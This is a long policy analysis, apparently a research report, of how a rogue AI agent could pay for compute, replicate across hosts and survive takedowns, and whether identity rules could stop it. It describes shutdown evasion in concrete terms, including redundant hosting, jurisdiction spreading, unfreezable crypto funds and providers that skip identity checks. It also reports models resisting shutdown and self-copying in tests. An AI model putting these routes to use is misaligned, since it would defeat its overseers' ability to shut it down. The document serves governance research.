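Money also limits the race, because a tenant pays for the GPUs while the model is still downloading. At Akash's average H100 price in November 2026, a server with eight of them costs $21.84 an hour, so each download adds about $24. If each host lasts one hour after the download, that hour of useful work costs about $46. An agent could instead keep five servers rented, and at least one would be running the model 96 percent of the time, even if each lasted only an hour after its download. That would cost about $2,600 a day, which the agent would have to earn.

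The third assumption is how long others take to detect and remove a copy. Bijmans and colleagues found that when the host they studied notified a customer about a complaint, it took a median of 48 hours, or 27.5 hours for attacks and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The host then often gave the customer another 6 to 24 hours to fix the problem. At that pace, the large model would be running more than 96 percent of the time. A more careful host would act sooner, but an agent that pays its bills and attacks nobody may never attract a complaint.

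Automatic detection would change the result. The examples above count time from when the model begins to run, but a provider receives the manifest before the download starts. If every provider recognized the agent and closed the lease within an hour, the large model would never finish downloading, though the small model would still have most of the hour to work.

Replacing a host also requires a capable agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems had shown an ability to resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. It mentions that models could not reliably pass identity checks at cloud companies. Akash's wallet route has no such check. The report also says the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, so its assessment may already be out of date.

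### Copies that fail together

Five copies help much less if one decision can stop them all. If all five copies of the large model depend on the same data centre and go down together after an hour, the agent is running 47 percent of the time, no more than with one copy.

Shared dependencies can be hard to see from outside. In 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's software, and caused a major outage (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). Railway called the suspension a mistake. Its customers depended on Google even though they had not rented from it directly. Some GPU marketplaces also resell other companies' machines, so an agent that rents from three marketplaces may be using machines that all belong to one company.

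The password-stealing malware StealC shows that restarting after a takedown can work but can also fail. In June 2026, police and Microsoft announced that they had dismantled hundreds of servers and domains linked to StealC and other malware. StealC's operators rebuilt their network, but in November police took down more than 100 of its servers. Investigators had traced the new network to a single bulletproof host, Virtualine, according to *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026). The police made no arrests, so the operators may be able to rebuild again.

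Virtualine had advertised that it ignored complaints. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FBI seized the company's web domain in October with a court's approval. A host that refuses to remove anyone may keep a copy running for longer, but it also gathers many wanted tenants in one place and gives the police a reason to go after all of them.

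An agent could avoid a complete shutdown by spreading its copies across unrelated hosts in different countries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that each host could then remove its own copy, but no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere.

Sality, a botnet whose machines communicated directly with one another, survived for years without a central server. At its peak it had as many as one million infected computers, and its operator paid no rent for them. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that investigators disrupted it on 31 August 2026 by redirecting the infected computers' traffic away from the criminals' systems, which they could do without first cleaning every computer. The same method would be less effective against an agent with a complete model on each machine, because the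 copies could keep running without outside instructions. They would still need a connection to pay for their machines and order new ones.

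## Which of an agent's needs can be met without an operator who can refuse?

An agent can keep money, a small memory and an identity on a blockchain, where no operator can delete them. It still needs other people to run its program, supply its model's output and pay for its work, and any of them can refuse. If the agent buys model output by the token, it needs only a small server, which makes hosts much easier to find, but it also depends on a seller who can refuse to serve it.

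| Need | Takedown-resistant option | Cost | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | ether in a wallet | 0.2 to 22 cents per transfer | nobody for ether; the issuer for a stablecoin |
| Memory, 10 KB of notes | an Ethereum contract | 23 cents to $23 per saved version | nobody, once stored |
| Model weights, 500 GB | a permanent storage network | about $5,000, at $10 per GB | owners of storage machines and download sites |
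| Communication | many independent relays, or a blockchain | free, or 0.6 to 64 cents per 1,000 bytes | each relay, the host and its internet carrier |
| Compute | a canister, for very small models only | $524 a day for eight rented H100s; about $3 a month for a small server | the provider |
| Accounts and tools | an identity registered on a blockchain | a transaction fee | every website or tool owner |
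| Income | a wallet that can receive money from anyone | none | customers |

The Ethereum prices in the table run from the median gas price on 26 November 2026 to the much higher price a week later.

### Money, memory and model weights

Nobody can freeze the ether in an agent's wallet, but its value can fall while the agent's bills, mostly priced in dollars, stay the same. A dollar stablecoin avoids that problem but has an issuer. Circle, which issues USDC, can block any address from moving USDC, and in August 2022 it blocked addresses on the Tornado Cash sanctions list.

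An agent can reduce the risk by saving in ether and buying USDC only when it has to pay a bill. It can buy the USDC through an exchange contract, which doesn't require an account. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 605 wallets linked to registered AI agents. About 15 percent of the transactions those wallets sent in the first seven months of 2026 were trades on such exchanges.

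An agent's memory can be very small. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (2026) describes an agent on a server with 256 MB of RAM. It wakes every two hours, reads a file of notes from its last session, works for a while and stops. Storing 10 KB of notes as contract code takes about 2.2 million gas. Anyone can read a blockchain, so the agent would have to encrypt the notes to keep them private and store the key on a machine off the chain.

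Storing the large example model's 500 GB of parameters this way would be much harder. It would take 100 trillion gas. At the gas price on 26 November, that would cost 6,200 ether, or about $10.5 million, even if the purchase did not drive up the fee.

Storage networks are far cheaper. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents keep their reference documents on IPFS and Arweave. IPFS finds a file by a fingerprint of its contents, so an altered copy has a different address. The file disappears if nobody chooses to keep it. Arweave charges once and pays the owners of its storage machines over many years. Its price depends on the value of its token, and there is no well-established figure for December 2026. At $10 per gigabyte, roughly in line with earlier years, storing 500 GB would cost $5,000. Each machine's owner can decline to store a particular file, and the websites most people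 use to read Arweave can block it.

An agent rarely needs to pay to store its model, because many people already keep copies of popular open-weight models. It can store the model's 32-byte fingerprint on a blockchain, download the parameters from whoever still offers them, and check that they match. As a precaution, it could also rent ordinary cloud storage at about two cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping three copies with unrelated companies would cost $30 a month, and the agent would lose its model only if all three companies deleted their copies.

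### Messages and accounts

An agent can send messages without relying on any particular messaging company, though its host or internet carrier can still cut it off. On Nostr, an open messaging protocol, users sign their messages with a private key and send them to several relays, servers run by different people. If one relay refuses a message, readers can get it from another.

An agent can also write a message into an Ethereum transaction, where nobody can delete it. But readers have to know where to look, and most potential customers use email and large commercial websites.

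Those websites can close an agent's account at any time. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, by samiopenlife, is written in the voice of an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. One service's access key stopped working, the Japanese website Zenn suspended the agent's account without giving a reason, and users of a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. All five ways it had tried to earn money failed within 40 days. The agent on the 256 MB server had similar trouble on the discussion site Hacker News, which hid its posts from other users.

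A blockchain can give an agent an identity that no website can revoke. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities registered under EIP-8004, an Ethereum standard that links an agent's wallet to a description of its abilities and to ratings from those who have dealt with it. But no website has to accept these identities, and customers can learn very little from most of them. BNB Smart Chain had the most identities, 238,206, but only 11,705 ratings, so at least 95 percent of the agents registered there had none.

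### Buying a model's output by the token

An agent can run without renting GPUs, as a small program that sends prompts to a seller and pays for the text it gets back. The agent on the 256 MB server works this way, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

Paying per token is much cheaper for an agent with a modest workload. An agent that wakes 12 times a day and uses 50,000 tokens each time would spend $1.20 to $2.40 a day at AkashML's price of $2 to $4 per million tokens, compared with $524 for a server that can run the large example model.

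Such small purchases don't suit payment cards. Jin and colleagues cite a standard card fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, which is 30 times the price of a one-cent purchase. Several companies have therefore designed ways for software to pay other software. The most widely used is x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Base's *Pay for services with x402* sets out the steps:

1. The agent requests data or a model's output from a website.
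2. The website replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the currency and the blockchain to use.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.

A company called a facilitator then usually submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee. No person has to approve the purchase.

Venice, a company that sells output from AI models, accepts x402 payments from anyone with a suitable wallet. The customer needs no account or access key, but signs a message to prove control of the wallet, deposits USDC on the Base or Solana blockchain, and spends the balance on model output. Qu and colleagues list two other services that accept cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API.

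Hu and Long cite Venice as evidence that an agent can already buy its own inference. An agent can do this without showing identification, but it still needs a company's consent, contrary to their description, because Venice is a company and can block the agent's wallet.

Others can also prevent the purchase. Circle can freeze the agent's USDC, and the facilitator can decline to submit the payment. The owners of the GPUs that run the model can stop serving Venice. The developer of a closed model, one whose parameters are unpublished, can withdraw it. Venice's *Crypto RPC* advises agents to look up the available models each time, because Venice often adds and retires them. Agents also commonly depend on companies for websites, data feeds and access to blockchain nodes. Venice sells node access too, so a single refusal could cut an agent off from both its model and a blockchain.

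Buying through a reseller puts more parties between the agent and the hardware. An agent can pay OpenRouter, which passes the prompt to AkashML, which runs the model on a machine rented from an Akash provider. The agent never deals with the provider, but the provider can still close the lease.

### Does this remove the point of refusal?

An agent that buys a model's output instead of renting a large GPU server can still be refused, but by the seller of the output rather than the server's owner. This helps because the agent's own program can then run on almost any cheap computer. If several companies sell output from the same open-weight model, the agent can also switch between them in seconds.

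But the seller learns more about the agent than a GPU provider might. Unless the seller runs the model in a TEE, it can read every prompt, including the agent's instructions and plans. A seller that wants to refuse rogue agents can therefore look for signs of them in the prompts, even if each agent uses a new wallet.

An agent's choice of model also affects who can refuse it. An agent that relies on Claude has to find another model if Anthropic and its authorised resellers turn it away. It could keep a smaller open-weight model in reserve, such as one that fits on a single gaming card. It would then need only a provider willing to rent it that card, but the model would be less capable.

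### The argument that self-supporting agents are near

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels on the way to full independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uses tools and carries out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | the sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
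| 2 | earns enough to pay its own bills | the host shuts down the machine |
| 3 | rents new machines and copies itself onto them | others remove the copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | also revises its methods and code when conditions change | no single party acting alone |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers its running costs over the same period, such as a week.

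Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility because software can already control a wallet, rent a server, do paid work and test changes to its own code. They accept that high costs and low earnings help explain why no fully independent agent exists yet, but argue that an agent does not need to be profitable at everything, or all the time. It could specialize in one kind of work and stop running when there is none.

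An agent that is switched off costs almost nothing, because its notes can stay in a smart contract and its money in a wallet. But it needs something to start it again, such as a scheduled task on a cheap server.

They also argue that developers could gain from an agent they don't control. Websites often suspend agents' accounts, so a developer may earn more from an agent that can move elsewhere. The developer could program the agent to pay part of its surplus into a wallet they share. Others might release an agent simply as an experiment.

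Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disputes both the independence and the value of such agents. He was criticizing Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project called Conway. According to Bankless, an Automaton agent monitors its wallet balance and has to earn enough to keep running. CryptoRank reports Buterin's objection that this supposedly sovereign agent runs on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could therefore cut off its model. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his other objection, that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" currently produces worthless content instead of solving people's problems.

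The first objection is correct for any agent that uses a closed model, but it is weaker if the agent can switch to an open-weight one. The second is about whether anyone should build such agents, and an agent could support itself even if Buterin is right.

Allen and colleagues are more cautious about payments. They see promise in low fees and in wallets that don't require a human owner, but argue that the industry still has to show that agents are better off paying by blockchain than through ordinary payment companies.

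### Agents hosted on Akash

Narahari built Akash Agents, a one-click hosting service launched in March 2026 (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). It offers two open-source agent programs. OpenClaw connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and carries out tasks for its user, and Hermes comes from the AI company Nous Research. The user picks one and supplies an access key for AkashML and another for the Akash Console.

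An agent that uses those keys is far from independent. The Console takes only cards, so a person normally pays for the agent and can shut it down. The agent is therefore at Qu and colleagues' first level, even though it runs on a decentralized network.

AkashGuard, an agent from a February 2026 hackathon, comes closer to managing its own hosting. It checks a group of running programs every 30 seconds and, when one fails, uses a Llama model on AkashML to diagnose the problem. If the model's confidence is above 70 percent, AkashGuard closes the lease, orders a new one and accepts a provider's bid without anyone's approval. It then uses one of Venice's models to check a screenshot and confirm that the replacement works.

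AkashGuard shows that software can already handle the routine steps of moving to a new host. But the agent was repairing services for its developers, not evading people who wanted to shut it down, and it relied on two sellers of model output.

### What agents can earn

The best test of whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

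The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put the score at 16.1 percent, and Clark dates it to July 2026. By either figure, the score had risen more than sixfold in about nine months, so newer models may already score higher.

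According to The Decoder, the projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. If clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent's expected income per attempt would be $600 multiplied by its success rate. The table compares that income with the Center for AI Safety's per-project spending limit for each model.

| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
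|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

The models were therefore close to covering their costs on paper. They may have made a profit, because the center set the limits high enough that most attempts would finish below them. But the calculation assumes that the models succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. It also leaves out the cost of the agent's machine, which had over 30 professional programs and, for some projects, a data-center GPU.

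A bigger problem is that the agent would disappoint about five clients out of six, and a freelance website would probably not keep a seller with that record for long. The agent could avoid this by submitting only its good work, but models are bad at judging which work is good. An AI system that the center used to grade the projects accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering.

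The highest scores also belong to closed models. None of the eight systems in the center's published ranking has downloadable parameters, so the agents most likely to earn enough to cover their own costs depend on companies that can refuse to serve them.

### What agents have earned

Agents that have tried to support themselves have earned much less than these calculations suggest. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a programmer's grant proposal, describes an agent that received a server and 21.5 USDC in August 2026. After a month, it had earned 1.11 USDC. The server cost about $10 a day, which over the month comes to about 270 times the agent's earnings, although the proposal says 125 times.

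| Agent | Period | Income per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund proposal | one month | 4 cents | about $10 |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | 63 cents | $30 |
| *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* | 41 days | 16 cents | not established |
| Blog-writing agent cited by Qu and colleagues | one week | about $29 | not established |

These are individual accounts, mostly by the people who ran the agents, and they can't show what a better agent would earn. The exception is the blog-writing agent, which published more than 2,000 posts and made about $200 in a week, enough to pay for a small server and several million tokens a day. But it depended on a website's operator agreeing to publish the posts and share revenue, and one good week is little evidence of a lasting income.

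The agent in the Manifund proposal was capable but had trouble finding customers. It submitted work for 50 bounties, which are tasks with a posted reward, and nobody rejected any of it. It came first twice, once against 128 people. But it never made a sale, and all its income came from bounties that humans had posted.

Its owner then counted the services for sale through an x402 registry. On 21 August 2026, the registry had 15,155 listings, with total sales of about $32,000 over 30 days. One gift card service accounted for 68 percent of those sales, and the median listing made two cents a month.

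### How large is the market for agents' services?

Reported figures for x402 as a whole are much larger. Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base over 30 days, in data collected on 3 August 2026, and describe an active market of frequent, small purchases. The payments totaled $639,049 across 84,314 sellers. Each seller received an average of $7.58 for the month, less than the daily cost of the server in the Manifund proposal.

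Even that average is probably too high, because many of the payments may not be purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced where the money came from and went in 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million in total, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money provably circulated within a closed group of wallets, and as internal if it was made within a linked group that was not completely closed.

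| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To someone outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets sent about 27 million payments to themselves. Faking activity costs an operator almost nothing because the facilitator covers the transaction fee. The fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000.

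Ling and colleagues do not assume that every internal payment is fake, since a company that manages wallets for many real agents can produce a similar pattern. They instead give a range for genuine trade. The upper limit is $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably fictitious. The lower limit is $187,861, the amount that demonstrably went from outside buyers to services in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers. The lower figure is about $671 a day across all those services, enough to rent 1.3 servers for the large example model, while the upper figure would rent about 138.

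Among the catalogue's sellers that had ever been paid, median total earnings were $3.96, and only 97 sellers had earned $100 or more. The catalogue is also a poor guide to what an agent can buy, because just 52 percent of its listed websites still answered a request with a price.

The market does not appear to be growing quickly either. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a study of x402's security, found that monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and then declined.

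### Money from speculators and donors

An agent without customers can still get money from people who want to bet on it. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents with their own wallets compete and create new agents. The agents' programs run in TEEs. Hu and Long treat the experiment as proof that such agents can operate on the open internet and pay for their own inference.

Qu and colleagues are more reserved, noting that most agents of this kind depend on issuing meme coins, tokens that people buy as a joke or in the hope that the price will rise. An agent can pay its bills this way while buyers are interested, but that doesn't show it can do work anyone needs. The social networks where it attracts buyers can also close its accounts. It is unclear how many of Spore.fun's agents covered their costs, or for how long.

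A donor could also give an agent enough money to live on. In Hu and Long's design, an agent that carries out a dead person's wishes spends no more than the return on the money it inherits, and anyone can add to the fund. The project simulates these agents and has never activated one, but the arithmetic is simple:

money needed = cost per year / annual return

If its fund earns 4 percent a year, an agent that costs $2.50 a day needs about $23,000, and one that costs $10 a day needs about $91,000. Keeping a server for the large example model would take a fund of about $4.8 million. An agent with such a fund would not need customers, but it would still need a host willing to take its money and, unless it ran its own model, a seller of model output willing to do the same.

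## Would identity rules for compute keep it from a rogue agent?

Identity rules would probably not stop a capable rogue agent from renting a machine, because it needs only one seller who doesn't check. They could do more to limit how many copies of a large model run at once, since few sellers have the servers those copies need. American officials proposed an identity rule in 2024, but it apparently never took effect.

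### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to draft rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden ordered additions that would make foreign resellers of American cloud services do the same checks and make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

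The department published its draft rule on 29 January as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In it, the department justifies the rule by explaining that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through resellers abroad who may keep no record of customers' identities, so a court order to the reseller may produce nothing useful.

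AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a company would have to collect the customer's legal name, street address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address. It would have to verify the customer's identity, with documents or in some other way, and keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The rule exempts Americans, but companies would have to make a reasonable effort to confirm that customers who claimed to be American really were, so in practice everyone would face some kind of check.

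The rule would not automatically bar a customer whose identity a company could not establish. Each company would write its own procedures for refusing or closing accounts, and could allow restricted or closely monitored use while it kept trying to confirm the customer's identity.

AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The revocation removed the basis for the parts of the rule about resellers and AI training. Trump's own 2021 order builds on an older emergency order about cyberattacks, which he amended in June 2025 but left in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025). The department may therefore still have the authority to require identity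 checks, but there is no sign that it has finished the rule.

Later American measures require less of cloud companies. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes guidance from May 2025 on cloud services used to train or run AI models for companies based in China. A seller may need a licence if it knows the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That gives sellers a reason to investigate suspicious customers, but doesn't require them to identify every customer.

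In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Because the bill only permits reporting, it would not require any seller to ask for a buyer's name. It is unclear whether the bill has advanced since then.

China's cybersecurity law has required real-name registration for services such as internet access and domain names since 2017, and the country's large cloud companies ask for it before renting out servers in mainland China. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, and does not generally require an identity check to rent a GPU.

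### Who would have to check on a marketplace?

The 2024 proposal assumes that a customer opens an account with a company. On Akash, a tenant can rent compute from a stranger through a blockchain, so it is less clear who would have to comply.

The proposal applies to any "United States person" who offers computing on which customers can run software they choose. The term includes companies organized under American law and anyone in the country, with no minimum size. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* also describes the proposal as imposing broad duties on the industry. An Akash provider in Texas with a single server would apparently have to identify its foreign customers, and someone renting out a gaming card at home might have to as well.

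The table applies these definitions to the main parties. No court or agency appears to have tested this reading.

| Party | Would the 2024 proposal apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Akash provider in the United States | probably | it rents out computing for general use |
| Foreign provider with its own machines abroad | no | neither the provider nor the machine is American |
| Foreign provider reselling American machines | indirectly | its American supplier would have to make it check |
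| American company that rents machines for card customers, as Akash's Console does | probably | it acts as a reseller |
| Publisher of Console Air | probably not | it distributes software but rents out no machines |
| Card processor or cryptocurrency exchange | no | it does not sell computing |
| Seller of model output by the token | probably not | customers cannot run their own software |

The company behind the Console could comply most easily because it already has customer accounts and payment details. An individual provider would have to verify tenants in advance and bid only for those on its whitelist, which would be harder.

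The exchanges' identity checks would not fill the gap, because an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly might never use an exchange.

Even if every American provider complied, the rule would not cover foreign providers, which can bid on the same Akash orders. The rule also excludes model output, which is a large gap because an agent that buys that output from a seller needs only a small server for itself.

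The proposal defines a customer as an individual or an organization. A rogue agent is neither, so a company that applied the identity check correctly would have no customer to verify.

### What models could do in RepliBench

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested some of the relevant abilities in *RepliBench* (2025). They divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's parameters, starting the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five leading models. They ran the tests in a closed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud companies.

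The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when Black and colleagues counted only the hardest versions. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

score = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model with a 6.7 percent chance of success per attempt would score 50 percent when one success in ten attempts is enough. Outside a test, nine failures could cost an agent money or alert a seller, so the scores overstate how reliable the models were.

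*RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's summary of its work, reports that models did well at renting computing power. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. But they completely failed even the simple identity check the institute had built. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

That result supports identity rules, but it comes from early-2025 models. The institute itself expected later models to do substantially better at the check.

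Its newest published results, in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, cover 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The models remained better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running. These combined scores don't show whether any model had learned to pass the identity check. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described such checks as an obstacle.

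Much more capable models have appeared since then, so a check that stopped every model in early 2025 may not stop the best ones now. But the tests were simplified, and the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to without being told.

### The dispute over denying compute

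AI safety researchers disagree about how much protection a barrier to renting compute would provide. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (May 2024), Segerie argued that the field paid too little attention to AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Segerie called for a nonproliferation treaty and warned that a point of no return was approaching.

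Critics of this view argue that an agent's payments for compute are relatively easy to block. The agent might make money through crimes that are hard to prevent, but it would still have to spend the money with somebody who owns GPUs. Growth would also make it easier to investigate, because a thousand copies send more traffic, make more payments and attract more complaints than one. Rogue agents would also have far less computing power than the leading laboratories, so they would fall behind unless the laboratories slowed down. The critics expect that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict the compute that rogue agents can rent.

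Others reply that there are too many GPUs to track. Private owners, small companies and data centres around the world have them, and many sellers ask customers for little information. One participant in the debate had recently rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check. Strict rules in some countries could also give others a reason to stay lenient and attract the business.

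The two sides are closer than this suggests. Those who doubt that anyone could shut down every rogue agent still think the world could close most of the GPU supply to them. They also expect the agents' position to worsen as manufacturers and governments control newer and better chips more carefully. They claim that some agents of roughly human ability could survive a serious effort to eliminate them, but they don't expect rogue agents to acquire even 5 percent of the world's GPUs.

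### One surviving agent or a large population

Suppose customers could rent one million H100s worldwide, and an identity rule closed 99 percent of them to rogue agents. The remaining 10,000 would make up 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. An agent needs only one of these servers to run one copy of the large example model, so the rule hardly affects its survival. But the rule would limit a population of agents to 1,250 copies, and they could reach that number only if no other customer wanted the servers.

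Money would limit the population sooner. At Akash's November 2026 prices, 1,250 servers would cost about $655,000 a day. Genuine trade through x402, by the highest estimate, would pay for 138 of them.

Akash is much smaller than this hypothetical market. It had 334 GPUs available in early 2026. Even if all of them had been H100s in servers of eight, they could have held only 41 copies of the large model.

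An identity rule can also slow growth by making new hosts harder to find. Suppose each copy looks for a new host, downloads the model there and then repeats the process. Without a rule, the search takes five minutes and the download takes 67 minutes. With a rule, the search takes three days. The table shows how many new copies each copy starts before its host removes it, assuming unlimited money and servers.

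| | Hosts remove copies after 24 hours | Hosts remove copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No identity rule | 20 | 600 |
| Identity rule | 0.3 | 10 |

The population shrinks if each copy produces fewer than one new copy on average. In this example, the identity rule alone doesn't bring the rate that low. The rule is enough if hosts also remove copies within a day, but not if they leave them running for a month. Sellers who don't check identities may also be slow to act on complaints, so the remaining copies could end up with the most tolerant hosts.

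One persistent agent could survive even in the bottom left case. If a small program on another machine looked for a new host after each shutdown, the model would still run about a quarter of the time.

Denying compute would therefore probably not eliminate every rogue agent, as the sceptics argue, but it could keep the number of large-model copies low, as their critics argue. Which point matters more depends on how much harm a few copies can do. A rule that closes most of the supply would hinder an agent that needs thousands of servers to compete with a laboratory, but not one that needs only a single server for a cyberattack.

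Smaller models also weaken the rule. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that most AI policy assumes dangerous models need large, visible data centres. That assumption fails if small models become capable enough or if people can train and run models on scattered machines. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. The estimate concerns training, but if the hardware needed to run a model shrank at the same rate, a job for eight H100s would fit on one after about 25 months, and a rule aimed at large servers would no longer cover it.

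An identity rule also can't stop a person from renting a machine in their own name and letting an agent use it. It doesn't affect stolen computing power either. According to corsummit, Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that models had broken into computers during tests and copied themselves onto them.

### Detecting customers who split large jobs

Some proposals use customers' identities to detect large training runs. A customer could try to hide one by dividing it among several accounts or companies, much as a money launderer divides a large deposit into small ones. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies to recognize the pieces.

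Seferis and Fist's method first sorts each job by its total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. The company classifies a job as training if all three exceed set thresholds, and as possible training if only one or two do. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job, a hundredth of the 10^26 that triggered reporting under Biden's order, so that the method also catches pieces of a larger run.

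The second step is to review all of one customer's suspicious jobs together. This means adding up jobs that ran one after another, since the customer may have passed a half-trained model from each to the next, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

According to Seferis and Fist, disguising the work doesn't help much. A customer can add fake activity to make training look like something else, but this cannot reduce the computation that training requires. They accept false alarms in their method because they consider an unnecessary inspection less harmful than a missed training run.

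The proposal depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can support the training of a leading model.
2. They can measure each job's use of hardware and data without reading its contents.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share reports about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The rule that would have required cloud companies in the United States to verify their customers remained a proposal, so Seferis and Fist overstate the position there when they say that companies already have to do this. Companies that commented on an earlier version told the Department of Commerce that their practices varied, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Without reliable identities, the second step cannot link several accounts to one customer. The fourth assumption is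 also largely unmet, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that countries would have to cooperate to change that.

The proposal identifies one case in which its method fails: training in which the separate machines exchange almost no data. The decentralized experiments it cited had trained models with at most 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, trained since then on Bittensor, has 72 billion, yet its whole training run used less than half the compute suggested as the threshold for a single job. The machines still had to exchange results regularly, which a cloud company could notice, but many participants used machines outside the few large clouds that the proposal covers.

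Regulators would also have to keep lowering the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later.

The method would rarely detect a rogue agent that only runs a model. Eight H100s perform at most about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need four years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. Detecting split jobs could stop an agent, or the people behind it, from secretly training a powerful successor, but not from renting a server to run an existing open-weight model.

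### Privacy and lawful customers

Identity rules would affect many lawful customers to catch a few dangerous ones. The 2024 proposal would require companies to record foreign customers' names, payment details, internet addresses and the time of each access. These records would show when and from where a customer works. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warned that the original order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track people online.

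Identity rules pose the greatest risk to people with good reasons to hide their names, such as dissidents who rent a server to publish criticism of their government. Customers without accepted identity documents could lose access. Small providers may also protect the records poorly. Someone with two gaming cards at home would have to store customers' addresses and perhaps copies of their passports, which a thief could steal.

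The proposal includes some protection against these risks. Companies would have to limit access to the records, for example by encrypting them and keeping out employees who don't need them. They could match their procedures to their size and the risks of their services. A company with a good anti-abuse programme could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

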